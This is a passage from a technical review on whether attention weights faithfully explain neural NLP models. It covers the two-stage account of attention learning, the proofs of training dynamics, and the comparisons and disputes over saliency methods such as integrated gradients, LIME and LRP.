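Position 1 carries no information, so its probe of 0.33 is no better than a guess. Positions 2 and 3 each rule out one wrong word but strongly favour the other wrong word, so their probes are close to zero. If the model divides its attention equally between positions 2 and 3, the average logits are 0, −2.5 and −2.5, and the correct word has a probability of 0.86. No other attention weights do better, so the best weight on position 1 is zero, even though its probe is by far the highest.

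In this case, gradient descent would move attention away from position 1 from the first step, even though the probe favours that position. With uniform attention, the average logits are 0, −1.67 and −1.67, and the correct word already has a probability of 0.73. The push on the attention score is −0.15 for position 1 and +0.08 for each of the others. Attention shifts according to how much each position improves the current mixture, while the probe measures how well each position would do alone. The two measures always favour the same position in a two-class model with a linear output layer, but not always in a translation model.

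Snell and colleagues say that such cases rarely occur in real data. They tested this on English-to-German image captions, using a variant of their model with a linear output layer, for which they could calculate the best possible attention weights exactly. The variant translates about as well as the original. The position with the largest of these weights was also among the top 5% by probe 53% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. A typical caption has only about 15 word pieces, so being in the top 5% means having the highest probe. The probe is therefore a strong guide to where attention should go, but the largest of the best weights was at a different position nearly half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such cases are rare.

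## Tests of the two-stage account, its failures, and later proofs, 2021 to 2026

The two-stage account claims that a model can learn which output each input word stands for before it learns where to attend, and that it learns where to attend because it has this knowledge. Snell and colleagues tested the first claim by training models without learned attention, and the second by making the words hard to learn and checking whether attention still developed.

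### A probe from a model without learned attention

In an ordinary model, the lexical probe and the attention weights shape each other during training, so agreement between them can't show which came first. Snell and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of each model with its attention weights held uniform, so that learned attention couldn't influence the copy's probe. If that probe still points to the words that the ordinary model attends to, a model can learn those words without learned attention.

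They compared two measures u and v by top-position agreement:

agreement(u, v) = 1 if fewer than 5% of positions score higher on v than the top position of u does, and 0 otherwise

They averaged this over all the output words in held-out texts. To count as agreement, the top word on u has to be among the nine highest on v in a review of 178 words, and the highest in a caption of 15 word pieces. Chance agreement ranges from 5 to 8% because the cutoff is rounded to a whole number.

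In the table, "uniform probe" means the probe of the model with uniform attention, and "own probe" means the probe of the ordinary model. The proxy is the bag-of-words model that Snell and colleagues used to derive the first stage. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Attention and uniform probe | Saliency and uniform probe | Attention and own probe | Uniform probe and proxy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
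| IMDB | 53 | 62 | 60 | 82 | 5 |
| Amazon | 52 | 50 | 62 | 77 | 6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 65 | 63 | 41 | 5 |
| AG News | 39 | 43 | 48 | 55 | 6 |
| SST | 20 | 22 | 25 | 34 | 8 |
| Yelp | 18 | 59 | 35 | 75 | 6 |
| Multi30k captions, English–German | 31 | 27 | 49 | 34 | 7 |
| IWSLT talks, German–English | 36 | 28 | 55 | 39 | 7 |
| News, Italian–Portuguese | 29 | 25 | 52 | 39 | 6 |
| News, English–Dutch | 36 | 29 | 60 | 42 | 6 |
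| News, English–Portuguese | 36 | 30 | 65 | 37 | 6 |

Attention agrees with the uniform probe more often than chance on every dataset, so models learn useful word-translation knowledge without learned attention. How much of attention this explains varies widely across datasets. The most attended word is among the uniform probe's top words in 65% of 20 Newsgroups articles but only 18% of Yelp reviews.

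A figure like 31% is hard to judge without knowing how closely two ordinary models agree. Snell and colleagues retrained each model from a different random start and recorded its performance when its attention first matched the original model's more closely than the uniform probe did. On IMDB, the retrained model had reached 87% accuracy by then, close to its final 90%. On Multi30k, it predicted 43% of output words correctly, compared with 66% at the end of training. On English–Portuguese news, it scored 0.7 BLEU, compared with 37.0 at the end.

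In classification, the uniform probe predicts attention about as well as a nearly finished model does, but in translation, even a model that can barely translate predicts attention better than the uniform probe. Either the first stage is very short in translation, or something besides word-translation knowledge guides attention early in training.

### The indirect link to saliency

Snell and colleagues use these results to argue that attention correlates with saliency because both agree with the probe. But the table doesn't compare attention with saliency directly, and two measures can each agree with a third without agreeing with each other. On IMDB the exact figures are 52.55% and 61.55%, which add up to 114%, so attention and saliency must both match one of the probe's top words in at least 14% of reviews. Even in those reviews they could match different words, since about nine words count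 as top. On Multi30k the two figures add up to only 58%, so attention and saliency need not both match the probe on any example.

On Yelp, the same figures are evidence that attention and saliency disagree. The most salient word is among the probe's top words in 59% of reviews, and the most attended word is among them in 18%. If both figures use the same probe, the most salient and most attended words must differ in at least 41% of reviews.

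The agreement is also much weaker for full rankings. On IMDB, the uniform probe has a Kendall's tau of 0.13 with attention and the same with saliency. For translation, tau between saliency and the probe is 0.02 to 0.04. Jain and Wallace found a tau of 0.37 between attention and gradients on IMDB. If attention and gradients were correlated only through the probe, we would expect a tau of roughly 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.02. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that most of the correlation across the whole ranking has another source, such as the attention weight, which is a factor in the gradient.

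The correlation is weak partly because of how the probe is defined. The probe uses the correct label, so in a positive review it ranks the most negative word last, whereas a trained model may reasonably give that word a large weight. This lowers tau even if both measures reflect the same knowledge about words.

Two choices affect how far the results generalise. Snell and colleagues found that agreement between attention and the uniform probe rises and then falls as the uniform model trains, and they reported the highest value. They consider the resulting inflation minimal, and it could hardly raise agreement from chance to 53%, but the table therefore shows peak agreement rather than agreement at the end of training. They also left out a dataset of spam text messages because two ordinary models trained on it from different random starts attended to different words. No account based on the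 data alone could predict where a particular model attends in such a case.

### Copying without word statistics

Testing the second claim requires a task in which words are hard to learn but attention would be easy to use. Snell and colleagues chose copying. Each input is a random ordering of the same 40 words, and the model has to write it out unchanged. A person would find this trivial, and they at first expected that an LSTM with attention would too.

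Every input contains all 40 words, and so does every output. The co-occurrence count C(i, o), which drives the first stage, is therefore the same for every pair of words. Subtracting the row mean leaves zero, so the proxy receives no signal about which word stands for which.

For comparison, they drew the 40 words of each input from a vocabulary of 60. If no word repeats within an input, then whenever a word appears in the input, its copy appears in the output, and each other word appears in 39/59, or 66%, of cases. The average over all 60 output words is 66.7%. The correct copy is therefore 33 percentage points above the average, and every other word is about half a point below it.

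Snell and colleagues trained 20 models on each version. Every model learned to copy when the 40 words were drawn from 60, but when the same 40 words were used each time, some models failed and learning was slower. Both versions have the same function to learn and the same input length, so the model's capacity can't explain the difference.

A third version mixes orderings of words 1 to 40 with orderings of words 41 to 80. The co-occurrence counts now contain some information, because they show which set an output word belongs to. But they can't distinguish the words within an input, which is what attention needs. Some models failed again. This vocabulary is larger than 60, so a small vocabulary didn't cause the failures either.

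This is the best evidence for the account, because the account predicted a failure that the researchers did not expect. Before running the experiment in March 2020, they thought the model would always learn to copy. Still, some models learned from orderings of the same 40 words. Co-occurrence statistics evidently make attention much easier to learn, but a model can sometimes learn it without them.

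Whether a model can learn the task depends on the random starting values of its attention layer. Snell and colleagues sorted these values into good ones, from which a model learned the task, and bad ones, from which it didn't. They then built models with eight attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and added up the eight context vectors. A model with eight bad starts was likely to fail, but replacing one of them with a good start made it likely to succeed.

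Eight random starts also worked with high probability. If half of all starts were bad, all eight would be bad only 0.4% of the time. One head is enough to represent copying, so the extra heads helped the model learn a solution it could already represent.

In another experiment, Snell and colleagues froze the word scores directly by training only the attention layer of a randomly initialized model on each classification dataset. The table gives the top-position agreement, in percent, between the resulting attention and an ordinary model's, with the uniform probe for comparison.

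| Dataset | Attention trained on frozen scores | Uniform probe |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 9 | 53 |
| Amazon | 15 | 52 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 19 | 65 |
| AG News | 17 | 39 |
| SST | 14 | 20 |
| Yelp | 8 | 18 |

A model can thus learn which words matter without learning attention, but it learns little about where to attend when its word scores are random. This fits the formula for how training changes attention, because random scores favour arbitrary positions. However, the test also froze the encoder and the embeddings, so the attention layer had only untrained hidden states to work with. This could have hurt it even if the word scores had been right.

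### Information that moves away from its word

The account assumes that each hidden state mainly contains information about its own word. Snell and colleagues tested this with a simple classification task. Each text is a sequence of 40 numbers between 1 and 40. Positive texts contain the keyword, the number 1, exactly once, and negative texts don't contain it. The researchers trained an LSTM with uniform attention and tracked the position scores.

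Early in training, the keyword's own position had by far the highest score in positive texts. The next position came second, and the last position was no higher than the average. This fits the account, except that a little of the keyword's signal spread to the next position. After long training, the last position had by far the highest score, the position after the keyword was still second, and the keyword's own position had fallen to about the average.

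Under uniform attention, the loss depends only on the average of the position scores, so it does not favor keeping the evidence at the keyword, and an LSTM can carry the evidence forward to any later position. This probably explains why the agreement between attention and the uniform probe rises and then falls. Because the evidence can move, the two-stage account requires attention to settle on the keyword while the evidence is still there. After that, the loss favors leaving the evidence in place.

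Aitken and colleagues found information moving between positions in trained encoder-decoders as well. They used an extended version of SCAN, a set of artificial commands in which "run twice" becomes "RUN RUN". To produce the second "RUN", a model needs information about which verb came before "twice". They compared a recurrent network with attention and a non-recurrent network that receives position codes instead. Both got at least 98% of the words right.

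With the effect of position subtracted, the recurrent network's hidden state at "twice" after "run" was almost the same as its hidden state at "run". The network can therefore get the verb by attending to "twice". The network without recurrence can't move information about the verb to "twice", so it attends to "run" itself. An attention heat map would highlight different words in the two networks, although both use the same information to produce the same output.

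Aitken and colleagues also measured the variance in a given word's hidden states before and after subtracting the average state at each position. On the artificial commands, subtraction removed 90% of the variance in the recurrent network and 95% in the other network. In English-to-French translation, it removed only 8% and 25%, respectively. Most of the variation in how the translation models represent a word must therefore come from something other than its position. In the recurrent network, it probably comes from the surrounding words.

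Almost all the reviewers of Snell and colleagues' paper objected to its assumption that information stays local. Snell and colleagues published the objection and agreed that information spreads across positions. They replied that a false approximation can still be useful, just as engineers use the concept of friction even though friction is only the sum of electromagnetic forces between particles. They argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that theirs had predicted the copying failures.

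This defends the account well as a theory of how attention develops, but less well as an explanation of saliency. Saliency concerns input words, and a probe is informative about a word only to the extent that the word's hidden state contains information about it. If that information moves to other positions, a model could learn its attention exactly as the account describes and still attend to positions whose words have little to do with the output.

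### Attention by position

The account also assumes that the attention layer can put its weight wherever the probe is high. Snell and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a task in which the output is the input words rearranged in one fixed, randomly chosen order. For example, the first output word might always be the 17th input word, and the second always the 4th. The inputs again had 40 words from a vocabulary of 60. Since the counts ignore word order, the first stage is the same as in copying, and the uniform probe behaved the same way in both tasks.

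Models always learned to copy with perfect accuracy within 300 training steps, but they always failed to learn the fixed reordering. Knowing how to translate individual words is therefore not enough for a model to learn attention, even when a simple rule determines exactly where it should attend.

Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to the LSTM's built-in tendency to learn attention that moves steadily through the input. Copying may also be easier because it allows a shortcut. In the input, the next word to copy always follows the word just written, and an LSTM's hidden state contains traces of the previous word, so the decoder can find its place by attending to the hidden state with a trace of its last output. A random reordering removes this shortcut because neighbours in the output are not neighbours in the input, and the model must therefore learn 40 unrelated positions.

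The work of Aitken and colleagues helps to show what a model learns instead. Since they split each hidden state into a position part, a word part and a remainder, the attention score, which is a product of two hidden states, splits into nine terms:

(position + word + remainder) · (position + word + remainder)

For the artificial commands, the term that multiplies the two position parts accounted for more than 77% of the largest attention scores. Adding the two terms that multiply the decoder's position part by the encoder's word part and by its remainder raised this to more than 87%. The network thus starts from a typical position and adjusts it for the input words. For example, the word "and" has no counterpart in the output, and its word part lowers the attention on it.

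The relative sizes of the terms depend on the task. When a network sorts letters alphabetically, the right position depends entirely on the letters, and the position term is negligible. In English-to-French translation, none of the nine terms dominates, although in the recurrent network the position term is the largest at the start of a sentence. Later in the sentence, the positions of corresponding English and French words differ by varying amounts, so position becomes a less reliable guide.

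Networks also learned to write a sequence in reverse, by matching the positions in the opposite order. They may have succeeded here, despite failing on the fixed reordering, because a reversal still follows a regular path through the input. The shorter inputs, at 15 to 20 words, may also have helped. An LSTM may be biased toward attention that moves regularly in either direction, rather than specifically forward.

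The two-stage account is compatible with attention based on position. Knowledge of the words can produce attention scores that don't depend on them, because training adjusts attention using the correct output, which the trained model doesn't have. Suppose a model has learned that "film" becomes "Film". When "Film" is the correct output, training moves attention toward "film". But the attention layer has to produce that weight before the model has chosen "Film", so it must learn to predict the useful position from whatever information is available. If the useful position is always the third, the layer can learn to attend to the third position regardless of the words.

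Knowledge of word translations would then guide the attention layer's training without appearing in what the layer learns. Aitken and colleagues studied only trained networks, so their results are compatible with this reading but don't test it. They do show that the hidden states contain the words' translations. In the translation networks, the output weights for "la", "le" and "les" all matched the word part of "the" better than that of any other common English word.

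### Proofs that derive the order and proofs that assume it

Experiments on a few datasets can't show that the two stages follow from gradient descent itself. Several theorems address this for simplified models, but some assume the order of the stages.

Lu and colleagues derive a weak form of the two-stage account for their classifier without an encoder. They assume that only the embeddings and attention scores of the topic words, which determine the class, change much during training. Nothing in the set-up makes one part of the model learn faster than another. Their formula linking the length of a topic word's embedding to its attention score implies that, early in training, the score grows with the square of the length. With 20 other words, an embedding of length 0.2 has an attention score of 0.02, and an embedding of length 1 has a score of 0.47. The embedding grows noticeably before the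 score does, but the two then grow together, so the theorem doesn't describe two separate stages.

The main limit of this result is that the model has no encoder, so information about a word stays at that word's position. Lu and colleagues then added a convolutional layer that mixes each pair of neighbouring words, made word pairs rather than single words determine the class, and found the same relationship for the pairs. This layer mixes words far less than an LSTM, which can carry information about a keyword across a whole text.

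Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, assume the order of the two stages. They analyse a transformer with one attention layer and one output layer that predicts the next word of a text. The attention weights depend on the last word so far, called the query, and on each earlier word. They assume that the model has no information about word order, that the texts are infinitely long, and that each next word always follows the same query. Most importantly, they assume that the output layer learns much faster than the attention layer, so they can treat attention as constant while the output layer learns.

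They call a word distinct if it occurs before only one next word, and common if it occurs before several. They then prove that distinct words gain attention throughout training and that, if there is only one common word, it loses attention. Snell and colleagues' account also implies this loss, because a word such as "the" is weak evidence for any particular output.

Among the distinct words, those that occur most often gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose one distinct word is twice as frequent as another, so that at the start it gets twice as much attention in total. The theorem gives

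(ratio of their attention)² − 1 = growth factor × (initial ratio² − 1)

When the growth factor reaches 5, the right side is 5 × (4 − 1) = 15, and the ratio has risen from 2 to 4. Both words identify the next word perfectly, but the model attends more and more to one of them. Tian and colleagues remark that attention may fall on only one or two of ten relevant words. A heat map from such a model would highlight relevant words, but a reader couldn't conclude that the other words were uninformative.

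The assumption about learning speeds may be stronger than necessary. In a small simulation where both layers had the same learning rate, attention still concentrated on the most frequent distinct words. In one- and three-layer transformers trained on Wikipedia text, first-layer attention also became sparse and then stopped changing. These results match the outcome predicted by the theorem, but they do not show that the output layer learned first.

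### Finding the one vector that matters

Marion, Berthier and colleagues (2025), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, study a problem in which attention is indispensable. Each input consists of L random vectors with d entries each, and only one of them, at an unknown position J, determines the output:

y = x_Jᵀv* + noise

The vector at position J has an average of √(d/2) k*, and all the others have an average of zero. The model therefore has to learn two directions, k* to find the right vector and v* to read the answer from it. The two directions are at right angles, so the signal that identifies the vector carries no information about its value. Marion and colleagues also point out that all the vectors can have the same expected squared length. A model then can't find the right one by its length, although the link between attention and length in Lu and colleagues'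 classifier would suggest that it could.

They prove that a linear model, which gives each position fixed weights, does no better on this problem than one that ignores the input. A simplified attention model given k* and v* gets as close to the answer as the noise allows, provided the vectors have many more entries than there are positions. They then show that gradient descent recovers the structure of the task in the idealised case where the model trains on the exact average loss rather than on a finite sample.

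Their model replaces softmax with the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that they apply to each position separately. This makes the analysis easier, but it removes the uniform average from which, in the two-stage account, the model learns what the vectors mean before it learns which positions to attend to. If the model's estimate of k* is at right angles to both true directions, positive and negative weights cancel on average, and training provides no signal about v*.

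With softmax, a short calculation recovers the two stages. Let k and v be the model's estimates of the two directions, both starting near zero, so that the weights are uniform. Let γ² be the variance of the informative vector's entries. Then the first pushes are

push on v = (2γ²/L) v*

push on k = 0

Once v has grown to a small multiple ε of v*, training pushes k in the direction of k*, with a strength proportional to ε. The model first learns to read the vectors, which then allows it to learn which one to attend to. This calculation covers only the beginning of training. *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (Dohmatob, 2025) gives an exact analysis of the same problem with softmax.

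### Noisy labels and other recent results

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, consider a classifier with softmax attention and training data in which some labels are wrong. Each text contains signal tokens, which indicate the class, and noise tokens. They prove that after two steps of gradient descent the model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new texts almost as well as possible. This requires the signal tokens' vectors to be long enough relative to those of the noise tokens. For a model that fits its training data, this condition is necessary and sufficient for classifying new texts well.

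Two steps is also the minimum under the two-stage account if all position scores start out equal, because attention can't change until they differ. But the theorem is about accuracy and doesn't establish that real models go through two stages in the same way.

The result also implies that a faithful heat map might highlight irrelevant words. When a training text has the wrong label, its signal tokens point to an answer that the training loss counts as wrong, so the model can fit the label only by using noise tokens. A heat map that highlights those tokens is faithful because they determined the output. The same model could still attend to relevant words in new texts.

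Han and Ghoshdastidar's 2026 proof for a keyword task is the clearest derivation so far of the order in which a model learns words and attention. Other recent theorems describe where training ends rather than what the model learns first. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* calculates the training and test error of an attention layer and the structure of its trained weights. It also finds that the layer recovers the components of its target in sequence, but this is an order within the attention weights rather than between words and attention.

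Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, prove that a softmax attention layer can learn linear regression quickly and reach the best possible parameters. Their proof uses a modified form of gradient descent that exploits the structure of the problem, and therefore does not establish the order in which ordinary training proceeds.

### When the first stage cuts the second short

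The two stages can also compete. The gradient on attention is proportional to the remaining error, so if a model has already learned to predict well with nearly uniform attention, further training changes its attention little.

Tian and colleagues prove a version of this. Attention changes quickly at first, but it slows down sharply after about

2K ln(M)/η

training steps, where K is the number of possible next words, M the size of the vocabulary and η the learning rate of the output layer. With 10 next words, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1, this is about 138 steps. From then on attention keeps changing, but so slowly that it looks frozen. A faster output layer brings this moment forward and leaves attention more spread out. Their simulations showed the same effect.

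Lu and colleagues similarly found that topic words ended up with lower attention scores when the classifier on top of the attention layer had more capacity. A more powerful classifier can correct more of the error itself, which leaves less of it to train attention. To help the model select the right words, they suggest using a weaker classifier or freezing it early in training.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) reaches a related conclusion by comparing ordinary attention, which averages over all positions, with hard attention, which selects a single one. Hard attention learns particularly slowly at the start. Ordinary attention avoids this slow start but produces a less interpretable model. The uniform average lets a model learn about all the words at once, and may therefore also let it stop learning before its attention becomes selective.

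This is one reason attention can be a poor guide even when nobody has trained the model to produce misleading weights. On an easy task, the model may reach a low loss while its attention weights are still close to their initial values. The heat map then reflects an unfinished second stage, and small differences between the weights may depend more on the random initialization than on the words.

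## What agreement with saliency proves about an explanation: the dispute since 2020

By 2020, researchers had judged attention by its agreement with gradients, leave-one-out scores and human word alignments. Since then, much of the dispute has been about these standards. If saliency scores are good enough to judge attention, a developer could use them directly and ignore attention, but if they are not, attention's disagreement with them proves little.

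### The case for using saliency directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most papers in the dispute never state whom the explanation is for. The implied user is a model developer who wants to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Bastings and Filippova see no argument for using attention for this purpose. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step, before which the encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Attention has no great practical advantage either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

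This argument is strong, but it applies only to the goal that Bastings and Filippova specify. They accept that attention may suit other users, and cite an experiment in which attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They also consider it legitimate to study what attention does inside a model.

Saliency cannot replace attention weights for that purpose. Koehn and Knowles's German–English model usually attended one position away from the word it was translating. Saliency might have pointed to the correct word and so hidden the shift. The attention weights showed which hidden states the decoder read, and a developer would need to know this to find where the encoder had put the information.

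### How far saliency methods agree

Saliency methods can give different answers. Integrated gradients, for example, moves in small steps from a blank text to the real one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two texts. This helps where a function is flat. If the output is σ(x) and x is 6, gradient times input gives only 0.015, because the sigmoid is almost level there. Integrated gradients gives 0.498, the full rise from σ(0) to σ(6). Inside a network, some words may push units into flat regions while others don't, so the two methods can also rank words differently.

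*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared integrated gradients with four other methods. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference text. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all possible orders of adding the words to the text.

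They applied the methods to 500 texts from each of five datasets. One model was a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they combined attention across layers into one score per word. The table gives Kendall's tau for some of the pairs ("IG" means integrated gradients).

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and IG | BiLSTM: LIME and IG | BiLSTM: DeepLIFT and IG | DistilBERT: attention and IG | DistilBERT: LIME and IG | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT and IG |
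|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| SNLI | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| QQP | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Across both models, the saliency methods had an average tau of 0.27 with each other and 0.17 with attention. These averages exclude pairs of similarly built methods. For the BiLSTM alone, the figures were 0.43 and 0.18, so attention was the outlier there, especially on single texts. For DistilBERT, they were 0.11 and 0.17, so the saliency methods agreed slightly more with attention than with each other.

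The BiLSTM was a poor test of attention, because using uniform attention weights instead of learned ones changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On SNLI, it scored 80.4% with uniform weights and 80.7% with learned ones. Unlike the SNLI model that Vashishth and colleagues tested, the BiLSTM passed a summary of each text to its classifier, so it could work without learned attention.

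### What a disagreement proves

On IMDB, the tau of 0.22 means attention and integrated gradients put 39% of word pairs in opposite orders. If every text has one correct ranking, one of the two methods is wrong about each of these pairs, but tau doesn't identify which one. The disagreement is therefore evidence that attention is unfaithful only if a single correct ranking exists and the saliency method is closer to it.

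Neely and colleagues reject the first premise because a ranking of words describes only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, for example, it may make no sense to ask which matters more.

Neely and colleagues found little agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT, with a tau between 0.04 and 0.18, even though both methods approximate the same kind of quantity. They write that low agreement between these methods doesn't make either of them wrong. But if both used the same reference text, at least one must have approximated the quantity poorly.

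In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) add that Pearson correlations gave similar results, so noise in the order of unimportant words is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They advise practitioners to have people check whether explanations match human intuition, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. The earlier version's advice to use diagnostic tests on the model fits the problem better.

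Attention is not always the method that agrees least with the others. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares explanations of text summaries. On one dataset, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest rank agreement of any pair, 0.75, while attention and LIME had 0.54. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines rank agreement as the share of feature pairs that two explanations put in the same order, so 0.5 is chance. A researcher who had used only LIME as the standard would therefore have found attention almost worthless.

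The second premise also has problems. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test in which researchers replaced an image classifier's parameters with random numbers or trained it on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods they tested fully passed. Most of the others still produced similar, sensible-looking maps for a model that had learned nothing useful. Later work found that whether a method fails depends partly on the task and the network, so one failure doesn't disqualify it everywhere.

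Saliency can be manipulated too. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that detects texts with a missing word and passes them to an unrelated classifier, which makes leave-one-out scores meaningless. Other researchers added a component to a model that leaves its predictions unchanged but produces large gradients at chosen words. The adversarial models built by Wiegreffe and Pinter and by Pruthi and colleagues therefore exposed a weakness that attention shares with saliency, and they give little reason to prefer one to the other.

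### Deletion as a standard

Many researchers compare explanations by altering the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the output changes. Ju and colleagues object that this uses one saliency method to judge another. When only one word is deleted, the test is the same as leave-one-out, which is itself a saliency method.

They demonstrated the problem on BERT, a transformer trained here to classify sentences from film reviews. They compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by blanking out the rest. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

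| Change made in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blank out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure similarity between methods instead of faithfulness. Their conclusion is too strong, because how the output responds to a deletion is a fact about the model. If a user wants to know what the model would output without a given word, leave-one-out is correct by definition. The experiment does show that researchers have to choose the question before the test, and that a ranking of methods on one question may not hold for another.

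They make a similar point about human judgment. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they removed the questions, the model kept the same answer in 64.0% of cases. A heat map that ignored the question would look absurd to a reader but could be faithful to this model.

Their third objection is to tests that reject an explanation because it changes when the text is slightly reworded. The explanation may be accurate and change because the model itself now relies on different words. Ju and colleagues tested this with a classifier that first selects a subset of the words and then predicts from only those, so the words it uses are known. They searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction. With 10% of the words changed, they could make the model select an entirely different set of words for 31.8% of the sentences.

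### Words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are always positive, so a word with a large weight may still count against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the word or image region with the largest score and counted a violation if the probability of the predicted class rose when the score was positive or fell when it was negative. For attention, a violation therefore means that the probability rose.

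The table gives the violation rate in percent for raw attention and for three ways of combining attention with the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight. Yelp and AG News are text datasets, and VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
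| Weight × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues attribute attention's poor results to its lack of a sign. But the scores in the third row have no sign either, and on AG News they account for most of the improvement. Multiplying by the size of the gradient can select a different word, so part of the problem is that the most attended word was the wrong one to highlight.

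In the three-word review "pleasant, superb, overlong", the most attended word is "pleasant". Deleting it raises the probability of the positive class, because its attention moves mostly to "superb". This counts as a violation even though "pleasant" is a positive word. Ranking words by attention weight times gradient puts "superb" first and so avoids the violation. A violation therefore shows that the word's presence kept the probability down, but not that the word was evidence against the class.

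Other methods also had violations. The rate for integrated gradients ranged from 4% in one model to 23% in another, and the rate for almost all the methods rose as Liu and colleagues added layers. They averaged over three ways of removing a word, so their results depend less on any one of them. They also say their results don't make attention-based explanations meaningless. In 69% of cases on Yelp, removing the most attended word did not raise the probability, so attention usually passes this test, but a reader can't tell from the heat map when it fails.

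### Trust as a standard

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether explanations help people understand a model. They divided 180 people without a background in machine learning into nine groups. All the groups saw pictures of birds and a network's predictions. Eight of them also saw explanations, with a different explanation method for each group. The participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The main score, reliance, combined how often they correctly predicted the network's successes and its failures.

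Five groups saw heat maps, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations. People scored significantly higher with two of the three other methods than with heat maps. These two methods explained predictions through concepts such as stripes or through changes that would alter the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the three other methods between 6.1 and 7.4.

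Despite the paper's title, none of these heat maps showed attention weights. The bird classifier was a convolutional network, and the five methods included LIME and SmoothGrad, which are saliency methods. At most, the results are evidence against saliency maps of images as an aid for laypeople.

Reliance is a better measure than a rating of trust, because participants score well only if they predict both the network's errors and its successes. But it can't show that an explanation is faithful. A faithful map may show exactly which pixels the network used without helping a layperson predict its mistakes. A misleading explanation could raise the score if it happened to look odd on difficult images.

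### Treating attention weights as constants

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for each word, so researchers look for approximations that take less computation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the input words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of it. AttnLRP passes half of the relevance at each attention step through the attention weights. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all of the relevance through the vectors that the model averages.

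They tested both on BERT, using leave-one-out as the reference. The table gives the Pearson correlation with leave-one-out, and a deletion score that compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first (higher is better). Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
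|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Treating the weights as constants more than doubled the correlation on SST, mainly through the middle and later layers, but made almost no difference on IMDB. The SST result is surprising because removing a word can change the attention weights, and leave-one-out includes that effect. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP estimates the effect badly. Its softmax rule assumes a small change in the attention scores, but removing a word is a large change, so ignoring the effect can work better than including a poor estimate of it. However, the two versions also divide relevance differently at each attention step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the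 role of the softmax.

The result doesn't mean that changes in attention are unimportant. In the three-word review, they reverse the effect of removing "pleasant".

The deletion scores support the objection by Ju and colleagues. On SST, CP-LRP correlates better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP scores better on deletion. On IMDB, both score about twice as well on deletion as leave-one-out itself. Leave-one-out can miss redundant words, so even exact leave-one-out scores are a poor standard for judging the effect of removing several words.

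### Changes the model was trained to handle

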